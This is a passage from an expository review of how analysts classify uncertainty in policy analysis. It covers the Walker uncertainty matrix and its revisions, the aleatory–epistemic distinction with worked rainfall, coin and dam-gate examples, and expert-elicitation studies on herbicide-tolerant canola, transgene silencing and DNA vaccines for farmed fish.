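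The framework was meant to harmonise terms, but by 2010 it had produced variants, because some authors had seen shortcomings in it and others had wanted to fit it to their own field. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Classifying and communicating uncertainties in model-based policy analysis*, reviewed these variants and tried to combine them. They revised all three dimensions and added ambiguity as a third nature. Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty Terminology*, a glossary for a Dutch climate research programme, summarise this revision and call the need for it ironic. Van der Sluijs, a co-author of the 2003 paper, also worked on the glossary.

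The glossary treats level as the most important dimension for choosing how to handle an uncertainty, and has five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At Level 1, *recognised uncertainty*, people acknowledge uncertainty but do not measure it. At Level 2, *shallow uncertainty*, they can list the possibilities and give each a probability, which may be subjective. At Level 3, *medium uncertainty*, they can only rank the possibilities by likelihood. At Level 4, *deep uncertainty*, they can list the possibilities but not rank them. At Level 5, *recognised ignorance*, they cannot list the possibilities, and they accept that they may be surprised.

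These definitions do not mention mechanisms, which removes one of the old conflicts. The drug that works for unknown reasons now clearly belongs at Level 2. The ranking at Level 3 is also easier to apply than a judgement about the strength of evidence.

But the order of the scale is odd in places. The manufacturer's guarantee for a pipe doesn't rank the possible lengths, so a strict reading of the definitions puts uncertainty about the pipe's length at Level 4, the same level as uncertainty about a climate that planners cannot predict. The glossary describes level as the severity of an uncertainty, but few people would call uncertainty about a pipe's length severe.

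A more serious problem is that the levels depend partly on what an analyst is willing to do. In the glossary, people are at Level 1 when they are not "able or willing" to measure their uncertainty, and at Level 4 when they are not able or willing to rank the possibilities. Someone who lists three future climates and declines to say more about them fits both descriptions. Because subjective probabilities count at Level 2, two hydrologists with the same evidence and the same understanding of it can correctly choose different levels if their professional habits differ and only one is willing to put a number on a hunch.

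Walker's lecture has four levels, which he also attributes to the 2003 paper, although the 2003 matrix has three columns. He added a first level for problems where analysts can reasonably assume that uncertainty does not matter much, such as short-term planning in a well-defined system. The other three correspond to statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance. His level numbers differ from those in the glossary from the same year, as the table shows.

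| What the analyst can give | 2003 matrix | Refsgaard and colleagues | Kwakkel and colleagues | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit measure of the uncertainty | None | None | Level 1, recognised | Level 1, if it matters little |
| Outcomes and probabilities | Statistical | Statistical | Level 2, shallow | Level 2 |
| Outcomes and a rough idea of which are likelier | Scenario | Qualitative | Level 3, medium | Level 3 |
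| Outcomes only | Scenario | Scenario | Level 4, deep | Level 3 |
| Not even the outcomes | Recognised ignorance | Recognised ignorance | Level 5, recognised ignorance | Level 4 |

In the glossary, "Level 4" means that possible futures can be listed, but in the lecture it means that nobody can list them.

In discussing Level 4, Walker quotes a definition from colleagues at RAND, the American research organisation, under which uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes, or when the parties to a decision *cannot agree* on them. This is a bad definition for anyone who wants to use the matrix to explain disagreements. Suppose the agronomist says that a herbicide-resistant weed has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and the ecologist says 60 per cent, and both are confident. Each would tag the uncertainty as statistical, but under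 the RAND definition it is deep because they disagree. The tag then records a disagreement that was already known, without helping to explain it.

The lecture also gives a good example of how a level can depend on a location. In the early 1970s Walker worked on a project for New York's fire department. His team used alarms from 1967 to 1969 to predict what share of alarms from each street box in the Bronx would be for building fires. They predicted less than 0.5 per cent for one box and almost 32 per cent for another about three blocks along the same street. In 1970 the two boxes had about the same number of alarms, but the first had no building fires and the second had 25, of which 12 were serious. The department adopted a policy of sending fewer fire companies to boxes like the first.

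Walker presents this as Level 2 because the analysts knew the probabilities. He adds that the policy would not have worked well if the pattern of alarms had changed from year to year. The Level 2 label therefore depends on the assumption that the pattern was stable. An analyst who doubted this could assign the alarm rates a deeper level of uncertainty, or she could leave them as statistical and add a separate uncertainty about the structure of the model, which assumed a stable pattern. Two analysts with the same doubt could therefore fill in different cells, and none of the redesigns prevents this. Thompson and Warmink nearly identify this problem when they observe that the levels can be hard to apply to a given source of uncertainty, depending on its nature and location.

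### Did the redesigns make analysts agree more?

The papers offer little evidence on whether analysts classify uncertainty the same way. Refsgaard and colleagues gave one completed matrix as an illustration and named reliance on expert judgement as a main limitation of the tool. They wanted modellers, water managers and stakeholders to discuss the matrix together, hoping this would bring them closer to a common understanding. That may be the best way to use it, but agreement reached through discussion doesn't show whether people would have chosen the same tags separately.

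Warmink and colleagues' case studies show that their method can give an overview of the distinct uncertainties in a model, but not that a second team would have produced the same overview. Thompson and Warmink later recommended the trees without reporting a trial in which several people used them independently. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau drew on a review of earlier frameworks for their synthesis. Such a review can show what users disliked about the old categories, but not how consistently they would apply new ones.

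Other researchers moved away from typologies or tried to absorb them. In *Quality in environmental science for policy* (2011), Maxim and van der Sluijs argued that quality criteria for scientific content cannot by themselves show how much an uncertainty matters in a political decision. They proposed a broader framework that includes the existing classes of uncertainty and also covers the setting in which people produce and use the knowledge. *Where do uncertainties reside within environmental risk assessments* (2016) objects that some typologies use contradictory terms and that none can cover the range of uncertainties in such assessments by itself. It proposes starting from maps of the risk assessment process and using structured interviews with experts to locate the uncertainties, and it applies this method to the risk that farm pesticides pose to life in surface water.

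Researchers could run a simple, fair test of the redesigns by giving one group of analysts the 2003 definitions and another the decision trees, asking all of them to classify the same list of uncertainties separately, and comparing the agreement within each group. They would need to account for the different lengths of the scales. Suppose one planner thinks a dry future is slightly likelier than a wet one, and her colleague will not rank them. They would choose Level 3 and Level 4 on the five-level scale, but both would choose "scenario" under the 2003 definitions. The finer scale would reveal a disagreement that the older one hid, and an agreement coefficient that treats all mismatches alike would count it as heavily as one between Level 2 and Level 5.

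## Why analysts differ over whether uncertainty comes from ignorance or variability

The nature dimension of the matrix has two categories, ignorance and variability. In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued that the choice between them depends on the analyst's model as well as the world. They called an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller can see a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (the matrix's "variability") if the modeller can't. Two modellers with different models can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently without either making a mistake.

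*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same argument about a coin toss. People usually treat a toss as random, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Walker and colleagues used a fair coin to illustrate variability in 2003, but this example works only for people who do not measure the throw.

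### How variability becomes ignorance

In the rainfall example, which uses invented numbers, yearly rainfall averages 30 mm with a standard deviation of 10 mm, so its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 100. An analyst who models rainfall as a fixed average plus random scatter will classify all of this variance as variability.

A colleague then notices that rainfall depends on the temperature of a nearby ocean. In half of all years the ocean is warm and rainfall averages 38 mm. In the other half it is cool and rainfall averages 22 mm. Among years of the same kind, the standard deviation is only 6 mm, which is a variance of 36. The two averages lie 8 mm above and below the overall average, which contributes a variance of 8², or 64. The total is the same as before:

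variance of rainfall = variance within each kind of year + variance between the two averages = 36 + 64 = 100

But the colleague can now remove the 64 by measuring the ocean before the rainy season. The table assumes that both analysts know all the averages exactly.

| Model of next year's rainfall | Variability | Reducible ignorance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ocean temperature | 100 | 0 | 100 |
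| With ocean temperature, not yet measured | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| With ocean temperature, measured | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The rain is the same in all three rows. If the first analyst classifies next year's rainfall as variability and her colleague classifies most of it as epistemic, each has described her own model correctly. A team can also turn the 64 back into variability by dropping ocean temperature to keep its model simple.

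Whether research can reduce an uncertainty also depends on the kind of research. *JUCAL* (2026), a machine-learning paper, explains that more observations of the same kind cannot reduce aleatory uncertainty, but researchers can often reduce it by measuring additional features. Another century of rainfall totals would leave the variance of next year's rain at 100, while measuring ocean temperature would reduce it to 36. The 2003 definitions depend on whether research may help, but they don't specify what kind. An analyst thinking of longer records and one thinking of new instruments can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently, even if they agree about everything else.

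The classification also depends on the decision being made. A town setting next summer's water rations can find out the ocean's temperature, so the 64 counts as ignorance. If the town is planning for a dry year three decades from now, nobody can measure the ocean in time, and the same 64 is in practice variability.

### Is the distinction still useful?

This argument, taken to its limit, would leave the variability column almost empty. Someone who believes that physical laws determine every raindrop could tag all of next year's rain as epistemic. Many engineers reject this reasoning because no analyst will ever have the necessary measurements. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li et al., 2026) describes aleatory uncertainty as staying the same however much data people collect. *Visualising and managing uncertainties*, a guide from EcoShape, a Dutch consortium that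 designs natural flood defences, cites the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's finding that even a rough weather forecast is impossible more than two weeks ahead, because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow too large.

This objection is right about spending. A town should not pay for a study that tries to predict the rain on a particular day next year, even if the weather is deterministic. But the objection doesn't refute Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who also thought the distinction useful. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, a collection of engineering papers, credits them with the practical argument that separating the two kinds of uncertainty lets analysts explore what they would gain from more information. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the tag describes the world or an analyst's options. Two analysts who agree on the quantity, the model, the deadline and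 the research they could afford have much less reason to choose different tags. The matrix has no place to record those conditions, although an analyst could write "variability, if we do not measure the ocean" beside the tag.

Mike Poole, a research manager at the British company Radioactive Waste Management, faced this question when estimating risks from buried waste over geological timescales. He considers the distinction between ignorance and variability irrelevant when building a risk model, since the model has to include every uncertainty in the same way. He accepts that it may matter afterwards, when analysts know which uncertainties affect the result most and want to know which they can reduce.

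Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had earlier given a reason why the distinction can matter. Ignorance about something that several parts of a system share makes their failures depend on one another. Suppose a dam has two gates, each with a 10 per cent chance of jamming in a flood. If they jam independently, the chance that both jam is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But suppose both gates will jam if the manufacturer made them with the same flaw, and neither will otherwise. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they have the flaw, each gate still has a 10 per cent chance of jamming, but the chance that both jam is also 10 per cent. An engineer who assumed the gates jam independently would then underestimate the risk of losing both by a factor of ten. Poole could get the right answer without using the word "epistemic", as long as his model applied the flaw to both gates at once. The distinction is still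 useful because drawing it prompts the engineer to ask what the gates have in common.

Some engineers think the classification matters only when it changes the conclusions. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States took up this view in a 2012 report on nuclear safety. Classifying uncertainty was especially hard there because nearly all the inputs to its method were single fixed values, which gave analysts little guidance on what to call random.

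### What the 2003 paper says about the line

Citing the engineers Baecher and Christian, Walker and colleagues wrote in 2003 that drawing the line between ignorance and variability is often "a matter of convenience and judgement", which depends on the problem and on what people currently know. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made a similar argument six years later. Yet the 2003 definitions still describe variability as "inherent", which encourages analysts to look for a property of the thing itself.

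Their list of sources of variability makes the choice harder. It includes technological surprise, which covers breakthroughs and the unexpected side effects of technologies. Some side effects fit the definition of epistemic uncertainty better. In the 1970s, chemists discovered that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. The chemistry hadn't changed, but research had revealed it. An analyst in 1960 who followed the list would have classified possible side effects of CFCs as variability, while one who followed the definition could have classified them as epistemic. Breakthroughs also surprise the people working on them less than they surprise others, so the right classification may depend on whom the analyst can ask.

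Walker and colleagues draw the distinction more clearly in an example about birth weights, taken from Morgan and Henrion's book on policy analysis. Anyone with the hospital records could compile a precise distribution of the weights of babies born in Washington, D.C. in 2000. The weights vary, but there is little ignorance about how they vary. In 2000, the distribution for babies born in 2020 was itself uncertain, so the analyst faced both variability and ignorance. The distinction is clear here because the example specifies the population, the year and the records, while entries in a completed matrix are often much shorter.

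### How people judge the same event

People without an explicit model also make this distinction, but not all in the same way. In *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, Fox and Ülkümen (2011) treat the knowable and the random as separate dimensions, so one event can involve a good deal of both. Their example is President Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. Bin Laden either was or was not there, and better intelligence could have revealed which. Whether the raid would succeed depended partly on chance. If an adviser had given a 60 per cent probability that bin Laden was there and an 80 per cent probability that the raid would succeed if he was, the chance of capturing or killing him would have been 48 per cent, which combines both kinds of uncertainty.

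In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Fox, Ülkümen and David Tannenbaum tested whether this perception affects the probabilities people give. In the first of four studies, participants judged matches between basketball teams ranked by tournament organisers. They agreed on which team the evidence favoured but differed over how knowable or random such games are. Those who saw the games as more knowable gave more extreme probabilities (closer to 0 or 100 per cent). The researchers found the same pattern when they compared different topics, changed only how they selected events within one task, or prompted participants to see events as more knowable or more random. The difference was larger among people who knew more about the topic.

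This is a difficulty for the matrix, which keeps nature separate from level and from the estimates themselves. Suppose one hydrologist gives a dry summer an 85 per cent chance and another gives it 65 per cent. They may have read the evidence the same way, but the first may think a good hydrologist can work out whether the summer will be dry, while the second thinks it is a matter of chance. The matrix could help explain the gap if the two hydrologists tagged the nature of the uncertainty differently. However, the studies show only that people's perceptions of nature differ and affect their judgements, not which perception is right. The basketball judgements were also not policy analyses, although experts applying the matrix have split their votes on nature too.

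The wording of a question may also affect the tag. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) compared statements such as "I am 90% sure" with statements such as "there is a 90% chance". In two years of *New York Times* articles, and when participants chose the more natural phrase, people tended to use the first kind for knowable things and the second for random ones. When both kinds were applied to the same event, listeners took statements of confidence as a sign that the speaker had reasoned about the particular case, and statements of likelihood as a sign that the speaker had considered how often such things happen. The kind of phrase that began a sentence also affected how participants completed it. A survey that asks experts how confident they are in a forecast could therefore collect more epistemic tags than one that asks how likely it is to come true.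 The study did not test this on the matrix, but anyone comparing tags from two surveys should check how the questions were worded.

### Conflicting definitions in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers want computers to report how uncertain their predictions are and why. They have therefore had to turn the two categories into formulas, which can give opposite answers.

Two trick coins illustrate the conflict. Anna knows that the first has either two heads or two tails, and she thinks both equally likely. The second has an unknown bias, and she thinks every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She gives either coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads on the next throw. Which coin involves more epistemic uncertainty?

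One popular approach measures how much the plausible models disagree. It uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A throw with probability *p* of heads has an entropy of

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands the same way. Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of Anna's overall prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if she knew the coin's bias. Her overall prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for both coins. If she knew which sides the first coin had, no uncertainty would remain, so the full 1 bit is epistemic. If she knew the second coin's bias, an average of 0.72 bits would remain, so only 0.28 bits are epistemic. By this measure, the first coin involves far more ignorance.

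Other researchers judge epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible. Anna has narrowed the first coin down to two possibilities but has ruled out nothing about the second, so by this measure the second involves more ignorance. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers measure uncertainty in language models, uses this kind of conflict to show that the same state of knowledge can count as maximal epistemic uncertainty under one definition and minimal under another. It also describes a third approach, based on how well the training data supports a prediction. Under that approach, an analyst would need to know which throws Anna had seen to rank the coins.

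Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think such contradictions arise because researchers are interested in more quantities than two terms can cover. They propose starting from the decision someone has to make and defining each quantity separately.

Analysts also use the word "model" differently. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, notes that machine-learning researchers, unlike physicists, usually mean the trained system or the class of functions it belongs to, because they have little insight into the process that produced their data. For them, epistemic uncertainty is usually about the system's parameters, and more training data would reduce it. Two analysts can therefore agree that nature depends on the model and still classify the same uncertainty differently. A machine-learning researcher who doubts the form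 of an equation might not consider that doubt epistemic, but in the matrix it is a standard case of ignorance about model structure.

Most policy analysts never calculate these quantities. But an analyst who labels uncertainty about the future climate as mainly epistemic might mean that the experts' models disagree or that very little has been ruled out. As the two coins show, these two meanings can lead to opposite classifications.

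### Ambiguity as a third nature

Some authors do not limit the choice to ignorance or variability. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a text for engineering students, lists error as a third type beside aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A student who learned this scheme might expect a separate category for a misread rain gauge, which Krayer von Krauss classed as epistemic.

In their 2010 revision of the matrix, Kwakkel and colleagues instead added a third nature, ambiguity, for uncertainty that arises because people understand the same situation in different ways. In 2003 Walker and colleagues had listed "ambiguities" as a cause of epistemic uncertainty, alongside measurement error and limited data. But disagreement about what the problem is fits neither original category well, because more data may not resolve it and it does not come from randomness.

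The idea came from research on managing water and other natural resources. *Uncertainty of a third kind* (Dewulf, 2012) distinguishes three natures of uncertainty: unpredictability is a state of the world, incomplete knowledge is a state of mind, and ambiguity is a state of society. Its example is a dispute over the river Guadiana. Some people thought the problem was too little water, made worse by a transfer to another province, and that farmers needed the water and had a right to pump it. Others thought the problem was too much consumption, with farmers extracting water illegally and damaging a valuable wetland while European policies encouraged unsuitable crops. Measuring the river's flow more accurately would not resolve their disagreement about which problem to solve.

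The third category gives analysts a better tag for disputes like this one, and a reason to think that talking to the parties may achieve more than another study. But it also makes the tags harder to apply consistently. Dewulf relates ambiguity to context uncertainty, the location where the 2003 matrix puts the framing of a problem. An analyst may therefore record the same fact twice, once as a location and again as a nature. Ambiguity in his sense also requires more than one point of view, so an analyst who works alone, or only with people who share her outlook, may never notice it.

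Definitions of ambiguity also differ. EcoShape defines it as different but equally valid interpretations, whereas *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making*, a framework for environmental policy, defines it as a conflict between fundamentally different frames. Such a conflict can exist even if one side is badly wrong. To apply EcoShape's definition, an analyst has to decide that neither side is wrong, which is often what the parties are arguing about. Hydrologists can investigate whether the farmers on the Guadiana take more water than rain and rivers replace. If an analyst classifies the whole dispute as ambiguity, the town that commissioned her report may hold a meeting to discuss the parties' views when it should have installed meters on the wells to measure water use.

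## Studies in which several experts applied the matrix to one case

The matrix's definitions allow two analysts to classify the same uncertainty differently, but only a trial can show whether they do. Krayer von Krauss ran the first two trials for his doctoral thesis. In 2003 he interviewed seven experts about a genetically modified oilseed crop, and in 2005 he interviewed five about a puzzle in plant genetics. A Norwegian group later used the same approach with twelve scientists who worked on vaccines for farmed fish.

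Walker and colleagues designed the matrix for people carrying out or reviewing an assessment. Krayer von Krauss could not access such a team, so he recruited outside experts who had never seen the matrix. To avoid intimidating or confusing them, he built its concepts into interview questions instead of asking them to fill in the grid.

### Seven experts on herbicide-tolerant canola

Canola is an edible kind of rapeseed. The company AgrEvo had modified one line to survive the herbicide glufosinate, so that farmers could spray a young field and kill only the weeds. The worry was that the crop might become a weed. Seed lost at harvest sprouts in later crops as "volunteer" plants, and canola can also cross with its wild relatives to produce hybrids. Both volunteers and hybrids could carry the tolerance gene. The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) concluded that the crop would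 not harm farming, mainly because farmers could remove such plants with other herbicides or by mechanical means.

Four of the seven experts were research scientists at the same Canadian government department, Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada. The others were a researcher at a Danish national laboratory, a public affairs director at Bayer who had worked for AgrEvo, and someone who preferred not to give an affiliation. Krayer von Krauss acknowledged that including people from universities, regulators, interest groups and farming would have given a fuller picture of expert opinion.

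He began each interview with an influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show what affects what. He had drawn it from the APHIS report, and he asked the experts what was missing or unnecessary. He would count any disagreement about it as uncertainty about model structure. Most thought it covered everything important, and nobody wanted to remove anything. One expert wanted to add the contamination of seed lots with genes for tolerance to other herbicides. Another pointed out that a more profitable crop might lead farmers to plant more canola, which needs more chemicals than cereals do.

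In the next three parts of the interview, the experts looked for assumptions behind the APHIS conclusion, graded the evidence for it, and discussed possible surprises. These parts were meant to get them thinking about uncertainty before they rated it. The grading scales ran from 0 to 4, with a written description of each score. One scale concerned how closely researchers had measured what the assessment needed to know, where 4 meant a direct measurement and 0 meant one with no clear relation to the quantity of interest. Even with these descriptions, the experts' scores ranged from 0 to 4 for evidence on whether the crop could cross with wild relatives.

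In the last part, the experts rated the level of uncertainty in eight items, including the choice of processes in the diagram, farmers' weed control practices, and the overall conclusion. The scale ran from 0 (perfect knowledge) to 1 (total ignorance) and had three labelled bands: known outcomes with known probabilities, known outcomes with unknown probabilities, and unknown outcomes. The experts also said whether each uncertainty came mainly from variability or from lack of knowledge, and rated how sensitive the conclusion was to each item.

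For most items, the lowest and highest level ratings were far apart, yet each expert's ratings changed relatively little from one item to the next. Most experts stayed in the middle of the scale, while some stayed near the statistical end. Each expert may have had a personal idea of what a number on the scale meant, or some may have generally trusted the science more than others did.

None of the experts seemed worried about unknown outcomes, which began at about 0.7 on the scale. This is surprising because some had just described effects that APHIS had not considered. It may be partly because Krayer von Krauss asked them to discuss surprises from the viewpoint of 2003, but to give their ratings as if they were assessing the crop when regulators first approved it, between 1996 and 1998. When rating, they had to set aside any problems they had learned of since then. Krayer von Krauss also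 thought that some experts might have been afraid of appearing ignorant.

The experts rated the overall conclusion as less uncertain than many of the items it rested on. This can be a reasonable judgement, even though the outcomes row of the matrix collects the uncertainty from all the other rows. If farmers can easily kill the unwanted plants, it matters much less how many there will be, and the experts gave their highest grades to the evidence on weed control.

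The items also caused confusion. One expert said that specialists disagree about what a plant's "fitness" is and how to measure it. Fitness was one of the items, so two experts who understood the level scale in the same way could have rated fitness differently because they were thinking of different properties.

### The poker-chip test

When there was time at the end of an interview, Krayer von Krauss checked whether the expert's answers were consistent with each other. He gave five of the seven canola experts 100 poker chips each, which they divided among the items to show how much they would invest to eliminate the uncertainty about each one.

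He compared the chips with the expert's earlier ratings. To do so, he combined the level of uncertainty, *L*, with the sensitivity of the conclusion, *S*, into a measure of influence:

*I* = √(*L* × *S*)

An item with a level of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.4, for example, has an influence of √0.36, or 0.6. He expected a consistent expert to put more chips on uncertainties with more influence, as long as research could reduce them.

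The experts generally put more chips on uncertainties they considered epistemic, but he otherwise found little consistency between the chips and the ratings. He suggested that the experts might not have fully understood the questions, might have favoured their own research interests, or might have considered how much they expected to learn for the money. The last is a good reason to depart from the formula. An expert may think an uncertainty is large and important but put few chips on it because no affordable study is likely to resolve it.

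He plotted the experts' answers together on one graph, which could also have hidden some consistency. For example, two experts, Anna and Ben, might each rate two items and divide their chips exactly in proportion to influence.

| Expert | Item | Influence | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Seed dormancy | 0.1 | 25 |
| Anna | Hybrid fertility | 0.3 | 75 |
| Ben | Seed dormancy | 0.4 | 40 |
| Ben | Hybrid fertility | 0.6 | 60 |

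Anna and Ben are both perfectly consistent. But when their answers are plotted on one graph, an influence rated 0.3 has 75 chips and one rated 0.6 has only 60, so the chips seem to have little to do with the ratings. This happens because everyone has the same number of chips, while Ben rates everything as more uncertain than Anna does. The canola experts differed in a similar way, since each tended to use one part of the level scale. A fairer test would compare each expert's chips only with that expert's own ratings.

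Even a fairer version of the test would measure internal consistency, meaning whether one person's answers fit together, rather than agreement between experts. Anna and Ben both pass, although they disagree on the rating of each item. Two other experts could give identical ratings and identical chip allocations and both fail, because their allocations bear no relation to their ratings. Measuring inter-analyst reliability requires comparing different people's tags for the same item.

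Internal consistency still affects how to interpret agreement. If two experts give the same rating but neither understood the scale, the match may be luck.

### Five experts on silenced genes

Krayer von Krauss thought that clearer descriptions of the levels might make the answers more consistent. He tried this in 2005 on transgene silencing, in which a plant does not use a gene that geneticists have inserted. Scientists did not fully understand why this sometimes happened. Silencing can be a safety problem. For instance, if the inserted gene was supposed to make the plant sterile, a plant that silences it may produce pollen and spread modified genes to other plants.

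He had looked for experts in industry as well as universities, but only academics agreed to take part. Two of the five worked in the same research group in Basel. He also consulted two representatives of EcoNexus, a public-interest research organisation, who did not feel they knew enough about the topic to count as experts.

The influence diagram for this study showed the suspected causes of silencing. Krayer von Krauss based it on journal articles, with help from a specialist in Oslo. Most of the experts agreed that it showed the main processes, but they disagreed about several arrows. One suspected cause was where the new gene lands in the plant's genome. One expert said well-established findings showed that this played only a minor role. Another wanted to add another way it could cause silencing, and explained the chemistry step by step.

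These disagreements are much easier to interpret than the differences in level ratings, because the experts said which arrow they would change and what evidence they had. Another geneticist could perhaps design an experiment to settle them.

The disagreements also complicated the next step, in which the experts rated the uncertainty about the diagram's structure. An expert who wanted to move an arrow could have rated either the printed diagram or a corrected version.

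The experts scored uncertainty from 0 to 5, using written criteria instead of the earlier numerical scale. They scored individual parts of the diagram by how well they could give them a value.

| Score | What the expert knows about the value |
|---|---|
| 0 | Exactly what it will be |
| 1 | The range of possible values and their probabilities |
| 2 | The range, and which values are more plausible |
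| 3 | The range, but not which values are more plausible |
| 4 | Some possible values, but not the limits of the range |
| 5 | Not even what values are possible |

Low scores stood for statistical uncertainty, middle scores for scenario uncertainty, and the highest for identified ignorance, the thesis's term for recognised ignorance.

The experts scored the structure of the diagram on theoretical understanding, the amount of data, and their ability to identify the right structure. Krayer von Krauss averaged the three scores, which can produce a level that none of them supports. Suppose doctors have a great deal of data on a drug (a score of 1) but only a few clues about how it works (4), and can imagine some explanations but expect that there are others (4). The average is 3, in the middle of the scenario band.

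The experts' scores still differed considerably under the new criteria. For one type of small RNA molecule involved in silencing, scores ranged from 0 to 4. Taken literally, these scores mean that at least one expert knew exactly what the value would be, while another could not give the limits of the range.

One expert gave much higher scores than the other four, whose averages were between about 1.4 and 1.9. The thesis reports the fifth expert's average as 3.6, but the scores it lists average 3.1. A single unusual expert can make the ranges wide even if the other four mostly agree, so the ranges don't measure how much the group as a whole disagreed.

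The chip test again gave a mixed result. Among the uncertainties they considered epistemic, the experts tended to put more chips on the more influential ones, but Krayer von Krauss saw little consistency otherwise. *Diagnosing and prioritizing uncertainties according to their relevance for policy* (Krayer von Krauss, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008), the published version of the study, reports that the uncertainty analysis and the experts' willingness to pay led to different priorities. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the matrix to direct research money, because following the experts' ratings would fund different projects from following their spending choices.

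In his thesis, Krayer von Krauss gives two slightly different assessments of whether the written criteria helped. In the chapter on silencing, he says they had no significant effect on consistency. In the concluding chapter, he sees a slight improvement and thinks the criteria may be partly responsible. His design could not settle the matter, because the second study also had a different topic and different experts, and he had to drop the warm-up exercises for lack of time. Better wording could have improved consistency while less preparation reduced it. To isolate the effect of the wording, he would have had to give the two scales to comparable groups working on the same case.

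### Twelve scientists on vaccines for fish

The Norwegian study concerned DNA vaccines, a possible way to protect farmed fish from disease. The fish receives an injection of a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, which its cells use to make a protein that prepares the immune system for infection. According to Gillund's doctoral thesis, *Mapping Uncertainties in Policy–Relevant Science* (2010), the US Food and Drug Administration considered the DNA a drug, while a Norwegian directorate decided that a vaccinated animal was a genetically modified organism for as long as the added DNA remained in it. Uncertainty about how long the DNA lasts therefore made it unclear which rules applied in Norway.

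For *DNA vaccination in aquaculture*, Gillund, Dalmo and colleagues (2008) interviewed twelve Norwegian scientists about the fish's immune response, where the DNA goes in its body, and what happens if the vaccine gets into the environment. The scientists had different opinions about the consequences, so the researchers argued that risk assessments should include several experts. A companion paper, *Do uncertainty analyses reveal uncertainties?* (Gillund, Kjølberg and colleagues, 2008), assessed how well the matrix had worked. Krayer von Krauss co-wrote it, so it was not an entirely independent check on his earlier results.

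According to Gillund, the scientists identified uncertainty in every part of the diagram that traced what could happen to the DNA. They described most of it as gaps in knowledge that more research could fill. Only a few scientists attributed some uncertainties, especially those about release into the environment, to the complexity of nature.

The scientists seem to have agreed more on this point than the experts in the earlier studies did on levels. But Gillund argues against taking their answers as evidence about the vaccines, because scientists usually assume that more research will reduce uncertainty and cannot know beforehand whether it will. All twelve worked on fish vaccines or fish immunology, so they may have chosen the same category because they shared this assumption.

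Here too, some scientists did not quite understand the terms and others understood them differently, so they used them inconsistently. Gillund thought that giving examples from related technologies and pressing the scientists to justify their answers would have helped, but she was wary of steering them. If an interviewer explains scenario uncertainty by describing a vaccine that escapes into a river, a scientist may later put environmental release in that category because the interviewer did. The scientists' tags would then agree more, even though the scientists understood the category no better.

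About half the scientists saw no need to assess DNA vaccines more thoroughly than conventional ones. Gillund disagreed because she considered the lack of rigorous assessments of conventional vaccines a past failure that should not be repeated. The matrix cannot capture this disagreement about how much caution a new technology deserves.

Gillund concluded that she had been too ambitious in expecting a common language that would allow an absolute description of uncertainty. She still found the matrix useful for identifying uncertainties and getting people to think about them, and many of the scientists told her they had gained new insights. She suggested a second round of interviews, in which the scientists would explain their opinions in more detail, and workshops where they could argue face to face.

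### Who chose the tags?

These studies tested less of the matrix than their descriptions suggest, because the experts made only some of the choices an analyst has to make.

| | Canola | Transgene silencing | DNA vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Items and their locations | From a diagram based on the APHIS report | From a diagram based on journal articles | From a diagram of what could happen to the DNA |
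| Level | Experts chose a number on a labelled scale | Experts gave scores; Krayer von Krauss turned the averages into tags | Scientists described the uncertainties in interviews |
| Nature | Experts chose | Experts chose | Scientists described the uncertainties in interviews |

In the canola and silencing studies, the experts could suggest changes to the diagram, but they did not have to decide whether an uncertainty belonged under context, model structure, inputs or parameters. The studies therefore did not test whether analysts would agree on location, even though the 2003 definitions of the locations overlap. The experts also worked mostly from a list that someone else had prepared, so they did not have to decide where one uncertainty ended and the next began.

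The level tags in the silencing study can mislead because they describe group averages. Krayer von Krauss tagged one part of the diagram, with an average score of 3.7, as scenario uncertainty and another, with an average of 3.75, as identified ignorance. A policymaker who saw only the tags would think the experts had put these two uncertainties in different categories, when the average scores were almost the same.

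### Misunderstanding or real disagreement?

Krayer von Krauss considered several explanations for the varied and inconsistent answers. The simplest is that the concepts were new. *Using the W&H integrated uncertainty analysis framework with non-initiated experts* (Krayer von Krauss and Janssen, 2005) describes many of them as relatively unfamiliar, and perhaps somewhat controversial, to experts who advise on decisions. The questions may also have been ambiguous. Another possibility is anchoring, or sticking too closely to one value, such as the first number given. This would explain why the canola experts varied their ratings so little. The experts may also really have disagreed about how much scientists knew.

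He could not tell how much each of these contributed, even though he had interviewed the experts himself. The written criteria in the second study did not remove this difficulty. He and his co-authors also conceded it in their 2006 reply to the matrix's critics.

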